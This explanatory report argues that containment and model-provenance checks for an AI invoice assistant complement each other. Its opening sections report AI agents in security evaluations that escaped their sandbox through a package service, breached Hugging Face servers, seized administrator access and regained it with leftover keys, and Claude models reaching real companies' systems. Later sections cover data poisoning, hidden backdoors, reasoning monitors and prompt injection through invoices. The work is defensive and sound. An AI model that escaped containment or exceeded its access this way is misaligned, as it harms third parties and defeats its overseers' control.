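| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation, which connected the two cases |

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected cluster, a group of machines managed together. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and its checks found published software packages clean (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later account in which the only customer content the agents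 accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the tests.

Inside OpenAI, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and replaced a trusted file in the package service's storage with one they controlled. Any system that used the file would have run the agents' code, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The developers' computers in the invoice example are within reach for the same reason.

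The incident also shows why it matters who can undo a control. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked it because they were outside that machine. The agent got out through the package service instead. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights over the cluster, which gave them the powers of an operator, including the ability to create new connections between internal systems and the internet.

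Early in July, OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the known route and rebuilt the service, but agents found another flaw and were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. This first repair made the service harder to take over, but agents could still reach it, and it could still reach the internet. On 19 July, agents running a different model also regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left in storage.

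Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. OpenAI took longer to understand its side of the incident and began shutting down the tests 54 days after agents first reached the internet through the package service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

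OpenAI believes its current monitors, which read models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors with what it learned from the investigation, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar attack.

After the discovery, OpenAI stopped the tests, blocked outbound access from the research sandboxes and removed the package service from that environment. OpenAI's longer-term changes follow from the boundaries that failed:

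- High-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- These sandboxes may not reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a controlled service that provides cached pages for specific work.
- Two independent layers of network controls apply, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.
- Separate controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

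For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from, or while working with, an outside company's test environment. In each case, the model gained unauthorised access to a different organisation's real systems.

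At OpenAI, agents broke through an existing boundary, whereas in Anthropic's tests the boundary was not where people believed it to be. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, attributes this to a misconfigured test. The environments were supposed to be isolated and the targets fictional. A simple check of the network before each test might have helped, but a more secure package service would not have.

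Anthropic found the three incidents among 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. If most of the environments were isolated correctly, the risk for a run with an open connection would be much higher than this.

According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its records for about three months, so the delay occurred because Anthropic had not looked for it.

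### What carries over to ordinary deployments

OpenAI's tests differed from ordinary office work in ways that made an attack much more likely. The agents' task was to exploit software, and 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Wijk and colleagues report that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, some running an unusually persistent model.

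OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It later found in testing that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This suggests that ordinary safeguards matter a great deal, but the ratio alone does not give the probability that a particular run will go wrong.

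The incident is therefore poor evidence about how often an invoice assistant would attack its own package mirror. It would probably do so very rarely on its own, but a hostile invoice could instruct it to. The attack might also require less skill than OpenAI's agents showed. They had to find new flaws in the package service, while a company that is slow to install updates may run a mirror whose flaws are already public. OpenAI also forecasts that open-weight models will soon reach similar abilities.

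Anthropic's case applies more directly, because a configuration mistake can leave a boundary open whichever model is behind it. The company deploying the assistant can check for such mistakes by trying to contact a harmless outside address from inside the assistant's environment, before deployment and regularly afterwards. It should also run this test from the package mirror, because OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct route to the internet and would have passed the test.

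## Why containment complements provenance checks

Even if the assistant's environment passes this test, the model inside may not be the one the company approved. To find out, the company needs a provenance check, which verifies who produced a file, how they produced it and whether anyone has altered it since.

### Signing a model and checking the signature

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), adapts the usual procedure for signing software to models. Engineers from Google and NVIDIA were among the editors. The paper recommends model-signing, an open-source tool whose first stable version Google released with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer in April 2025. If the invoice model's publisher used this tool, the check would work as follows:

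1. The publisher calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and settings.
2. The publisher puts the file names and hashes in one list and signs the list with a private key.
3. The company checks that the signer is someone it has approved for this model, then verifies the signature.
4. Immediately before loading the model, the company's software hashes the files on disk and compares them with the signed list. If any file differs, it refuses to load the model.

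If *m* is the list, *s* the signature, *pk* the publisher's public key and *h*ᵢ the listed hash of file *f*ᵢ, the model passes when

Verify(pk, m, s) = true, and H(fᵢ) = hᵢ for every file i

Checking who signed a file matters because an attacker can produce a valid signature with their own key. The timing of the check also matters because someone could replace the file after it is downloaded but before the loader reads it.

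One signature covers the whole list, so the check fails if someone combines the weights of one version with the settings of another. The separate hashes let a company verify only the files it uses. A company can also refuse some correctly signed models, such as all those in pickle format.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. If a publisher does not sign its models, a company that downloads one can test the file and then sign the list of hashes itself. This protects the file from later changes but gives no information about its history before signing.

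### Build attestations, bills of materials and Atlas

A build attestation is a signed statement about how an artefact was produced. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework Google introduced in 2021, defines what such a statement should contain and how well the build system must protect it. At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the software and signs a record of the source and the build process. At Build Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key. Another framework, in-toto, combines statements from several steps so a company can check whether the expected people or systems carried out the steps in the right order.

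For a model, the equivalent of a build includes preparing the data, training and later fine-tuning, often by different organisations. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose a system that records this whole history:

1. Software alongside each job hashes everything that goes in and everything that comes out.
2. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that can produce signed evidence of which software is running.
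3. Each signed record includes the hashes of the earlier records it depends on, which creates a chain from the data to the finished model.
4. A log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones stores the records.

A company that receives the model can check its signatures and hashes, confirm that the recorded steps ran as expected, and then follow the chain back as far as its policy requires. In preliminary tests on two fine-tuning pipelines, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues work for Intel, whose hardware the prototype uses. They note that support for attesting graphics processors is still a problem, which matters because most large models are trained on them.

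An AI bill of materials lists the parts of the finished system. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main standards for software bills, added support for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026). The bill described in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) includes hashes of the model and its container image, the source of the training data, and settings such as the numerical precision. The invoice assistant's bill would also list its loading framework, agent program and three tool servers.

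### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed this exact list of hashes. If the files match the list, they are the files that person signed. Neither shows that the model is safe, or even that the rightful owner used the key. CoSAI notes that attackers can steal long-lived keys, so model-signing also supports certificates that expire soon after use.

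CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim, each of which leaves something open:

| Claim | Example | What the signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The model consists of files with these hashes | Whether the files were safe when the publisher signed them |
| Provenance | The publisher trained the model on this dataset with this code | Whether the dataset or code was malicious, and whether the record is true |
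| Property | The model extracts 93% of invoice totals correctly | Whether the publisher tested it honestly, and what it does with other invoices |

CoSAI expects companies to stop trusting a publisher that makes a false claim. This gives publishers a reason to be honest, but it works only if someone discovers the problem, and a backdoor can be very hard to discover.

### How a trustworthy publisher can sign a poisoned model

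A publisher can sign a backdoored model without knowing it, because much of the training data for language models comes from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). About 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

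The main backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing an account number on selected invoices is more complicated and might need more documents. But an attacker who can put 250 pages on the web does not need access to the publisher's computers or signing key. An attestation with the dataset's hash would be accurate, because the poisoned documents were part of the dataset.

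A dishonest publisher could hide a backdoor more thoroughly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how to add a hidden check to any classifier. The check treats part of each input as a digital signature and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can create a valid signature, so a tester who can only query the model would have to forge one to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

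Someone who inspected the model's internal structure might notice the added check. But for certain simpler models, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can distinguish a clean model from a backdoored one, even with full access to the weights and training data. This stronger result does not cover today's language models, so it does not rule out useful scanners for them.

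Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes one such scanner. Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner extracts text from the model, looks for possible triggers in it, and tests whether they cause unusual patterns in the model's outputs and internal activity. This requires the model's weights, which the company has for an open-weight model. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output, so it could miss a backdoor that produces a different plausible payment each time. A clean scan is useful evidence, but the company still needs to limit what a backdoored model could do.

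### When a compromised build produces valid attestations

Two rounds of malicious releases of Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision models, show the value and the limits of attestations. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, describes the December 2024 attack in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024).

In the first round, attackers put malicious code into a cache that the project's build process used. The boundary between untrusted content and the release build failed, so the project's normal process built and published the malicious package with a valid attestation. In the second round, the attackers published releases using an old access token that nobody had revoked, and those releases had no attestations. A company that required attestations would therefore have rejected the releases from the second round but accepted those from the first.

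The attestations still helped with the investigation of the first round by showing that the packages had come through the project's own build process, so investigators could concentrate on the source code and the build.

A larger attack in May 2026, Mini Shai-Hulud, began with 84 malicious releases of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. It then spread to more than 170 packages from various publishers. The SLSA project (2026) explains that the attestations on the TanStack packages correctly named the repository, the build service and the release process. A company that checked all three would have accepted the packages.

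According to the SLSA project, these attestations did not meet SLSA Build Level 3, although several reports claimed they did, because the build service did not provide the isolation that level requires. Without that isolation, code from an outside contributor could affect a later release build through a shared cache, and code inside that build could obtain its signing identity.

A monitoring alert for releases from failed builds could also have exposed the attack within minutes, because both builds that published malicious packages ended with a recorded failure. The attestations were trustworthy only to the extent that the system issuing them was contained.

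Better isolation would not have stopped a related attack in June 2026. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attackers used a Red Hat employee's compromised account to add malicious source code without review. At least 32 packages were then published with valid SLSA attestations, because the build service had correctly built the malicious source. SLSA's newer rules for source code address this by recording whether a change was reviewed, so a company can refuse packages built from unreviewed changes.

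If another organisation had rebuilt the TanStack packages from their source on a clean system, the results would not have matched the malicious releases. The same check could have missed the Red Hat compromise, because the source itself was malicious and a rebuild could have matched the releases. Rebuilding is also less practical for large models, since repeating the training is expensive and may not produce identical weights.

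### What containment cannot establish

Containment can miss problems that provenance checks catch. Suppose someone replaces the invoice model with a cheaper one that extracts 85% of totals correctly instead of 93%. With 1,000 invoices a week, the number of wrong totals rises from about 70 to 150. The new model reads the same files and calls the same tools, so everything it does is within the profile. Comparing its hash with the approved model's would reveal the replacement before it processed any invoices.

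The hash comparison is less useful when the company rents access to a model and so has no file to hash. Spoczynski and colleagues mention that a provider could serve a smaller model than the customer expects. Signed evidence from the provider's hardware could help, but the company would have to trust the hardware and the software that collects the evidence.

Neither control corrects an approved model's wrong answers, but provenance records can help the company find the cause. If errors started after an update, the company can use them to identify what changed.

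After discovering a bad model, the company also needs to know where else it is used. The invoice assistant's enforcement point covers only that assistant. If the company had a bill of materials for every system, it could search for the model's hash and find, for instance, that three other departments have the same file. ConCert, a project for managing containers, links each running container to its supply-chain record, so operators can stop every container with a particular package or known flaw.

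Searching for the bad file's hash will miss models fine-tuned from that file, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. To find those models, the company needs a record of which model came from which, such as the chains in Atlas.

The enforcement point, sandbox image and profile are files too, and an attacker can alter them. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) lists guardrails-ai among the packages that the May 2026 attack reached. Developers use this library to check the inputs and outputs of language models, so a company could have installed malicious code as part of its defences. A compromised enforcement point may be worse than a compromised model, because the enforcement point handles every request and may hold its own credentials.

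### The five failure routes under each control

| Route | What a provenance check can do | What containment can do |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs during loading | Refuse a file that someone altered after signing, but not one that an approved publisher signed with the code inside | Block actions that loading does not require |
| Backdoored weights | Refuse a replacement file and help trace poisoned data, but not detect a backdoor in a correctly signed model | Limit the tool calls that the trigger can cause, but not stop a plausible payment |
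| Prompt injection | Nothing, because the component's files are genuine | Block requests outside the profile |
| Compromised tool server | Refuse altered server software at start-up, but not detect an intruder who takes over the running server | Limit what the server can reach, but not correct false answers |
| An agent that exceeds its task without an attacker | Nothing, because the component's files are genuine | Block the action, if every way of performing it passes through an enforcement point |

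The company has to rely on other measures, such as the accountant's review and the daily limit on drafts, to guard against a backdoor that pays a plausible sum.

### How much protection two layers add

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to harm companies like this one through malicious files. Provenance checks miss 200 of them, a failure rate of 20%. If every file reached the assistant, containment would fail to prevent serious harm in 100 cases, or 10%. With both controls in place, an attack succeeds only if both fail:

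P(both fail) = P(provenance fails) × P(containment fails, given that provenance fails)

If the failures are independent, containment fails in 10% of the 200 attacks that provenance checks miss, so 20 attacks succeed. But the same attacks may be hard for both controls to stop. The table keeps both failure rates fixed and varies only how much the failures overlap.

| Overlap | Both fail | Only provenance fails | Only containment fails |
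|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 20 | 180 | 80 |
| Strong overlap | 80 | 120 | 20 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With strong overlap, four times as many attacks succeed as the company would expect from multiplying the two rates. With the greatest possible overlap, containment alone would prevent all the harm that the provenance check prevents.

Provenance checks and containment will probably miss some of the same attacks, because attackers can choose their methods. A skilled attacker who expects both controls will prefer a backdoor that sits in a correctly signed model and stays within the model's behavioural profile. The company can't eliminate this overlap, but it can avoid adding to it by running the two controls on separate credentials and systems.

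For example, suppose one administrator's login controls both the list of approved signers and the enforcement point, and attackers obtain it in 5% of attempts. They can then switch off both controls. In the other 95%, the failures are independent at the rates above. The chance of success is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 6.9%

Halving containment's failure rate from 10% to 5% lowers the chance that both controls fail only to about 6.0%, because most of the risk comes from the shared login. Giving each control its own login, with an independent 5% risk of theft, lowers that chance to about 3.5%, even if containment's failure rate stays at 10%. For the same reason, the company should avoid signing both its models and its enforcement software with the same key.

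### Binding the profile to the model

The two controls work better if the company approves the model and its containment together. For the invoice assistant, the security team could test the model under version 14 of the profile, then sign a release record with the hashes of the following:

- the model's files
- the profile
- the sandbox image
- the enforcement point's software
- the agent program and the three tool servers

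A launcher, a small program outside the component, would compare these hashes with the files on disk each time the assistant starts. If any differed, it would block the start and raise an alert. The hash in the profile already stops a substituted model from running with the approved model's permissions. The release record also stops the approved model from running under a profile that grants more permissions.

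A valid signed record can be out of date. Suppose version 13 of the profile allowed the assistant to read every supplier's record. An attacker who restored that profile and its matching signed record would pass the hash comparison, because the security team had signed both. The launcher should therefore accept only the current signed record and reject any that the team has withdrawn.

A start-up check also misses later changes, such as an update to a tool server while the agent keeps running. Koch proposes binding each approval to an exact artefact and policy, limiting how long it lasts, and checking it again immediately before an action takes effect. For payments, the company could have the enforcement point confirm that the tool server's hash still matches before forwarding a draft. Koch does not claim to have shown that the design works better in production.

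These checks will sometimes stop legitimate work. If someone installs a security update for the invoice reader without a new release record, the next restart will fail. The company can keep the last approved version available to process invoices in the meantime, unless the update fixed a flaw that makes the old version dangerous.

The launcher also needs protection, and any program added to check it would need protection too. The chain of checks has to begin with something the company already trusts, such as a hardware feature that verifies the first software to run, or a machine that few administrators can change.

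A publisher could also supply part of the profile. Roedig (2025), in *rulez*, proposes a "Bill of Behavior", a runtime profile distributed with software through the supply chain. The invoice model's publisher could sign one that covers loading. The signature would show who wrote the profile but not whether the permissions are narrow enough, so the company's security team would still have to approve it.

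### Using a bill of materials at run time

A bill of materials can also serve as an allowlist for a running program. *SBOM.EXE* (Sharma, Wittlinger and colleagues, 2024) does this for Java programs. It addresses attacks like those that exploited Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that let text from outside make a program download and run new code. A bill made when the program was built, however accurate, could not list code that arrived later.

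SBOM.EXE builds a list of hashes for every Java class, or unit of code, that a program may run. The classes come from the Java installation, the libraries on the bill of materials, and code that the program generates while its tests run. When the program is in use, SBOM.EXE hashes each class before the class runs and stops the program if the class is unknown or altered.

For PDFBox, a tool for editing PDF files, the list contains 43,152 classes. Only 83 are generated, but these are the hardest to handle because Java can produce a slightly different version in each run. SBOM.EXE therefore converts generated classes to a standard form before hashing them. This did not fully solve the problem for one of the six test programs, because one of its libraries created classes from random identifiers.

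In tests by Sharma and colleagues, SBOM.EXE stopped attacks on all three critical flaws. It also let three real applications run without wrongly stopping them, and slowed programs by at most 1%. The sample is small, and the design assumes that the bill of materials and the libraries it lists are trustworthy. If the developer builds the allowlist from a malicious release with a valid attestation, it will include the malicious classes.

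C3DRS, covered in a survey by Zhang and colleagues, also uses a bill of materials as a runtime baseline. For AI systems, *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* by Radanliev and colleagues describes a design that excludes enforcement. The design only issues a "Baseline Drift" advisory when the environment differs substantially from earlier baselines.

For the invoice assistant, a similar monitor could refuse to load any library or model file whose hash is missing from the bill of materials. This would block new code but not a prompt injection that uses only approved code.

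An incomplete bill would also make such a monitor stop legitimate work. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) found that none of the GitHub bills it studied contained all the minimum elements that a US government agency recommends. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that the standards describe how to record a dependency but do not specify exactly which ones to include. A bill for developers may list testing tools that the running assistant never needs, so the company should base its allowlist on a separate bill for the deployed system.

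The bill of materials also needs protection. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) tested four tools that read these bills and found that none checked the hashes of the listed components. The tools also did not check for a signature, so an attacker could alter a signed bill and remove its signature. Signing the bill therefore helps only if the monitor rejects unsigned ones.

### Whether one control could replace the other

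The case for ignoring a model's origin under strict containment is fairly convincing when the component's permitted actions can do little harm, as with a model that suggests tags for public articles. The limits apply whoever produced the model. MOAT, for example, caught its test attacks without checking who had published the files.

The argument is weaker for the invoice assistant, because the company would have to verify every amount and supplier independently, which is most of the work it uses the assistant for. Comparing hashes takes much less effort, and the company needs the same comparison for its enforcement software.

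Containment is necessary even if every file comes from a trusted publisher and passes its checks, because hostile text in an invoice can misdirect a genuine model, and an agent can exceed its task without any attacker. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents ran OpenAI's own models, so a perfect record of where the models came from would not have closed the route through the package service.

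If the company has to introduce the controls one at a time, containment should come first, because the assistant reads text from strangers and can act on it. Checking the model's hash against the approved one should follow soon after, since it needs no help from the publisher. Detailed training records may take longer to obtain because they depend on the publisher. The order could differ for a model that has no tools and reads only the company's own data, such as one that forecasts next month's spending, because a substituted or poisoned file would be a larger part of the risk.
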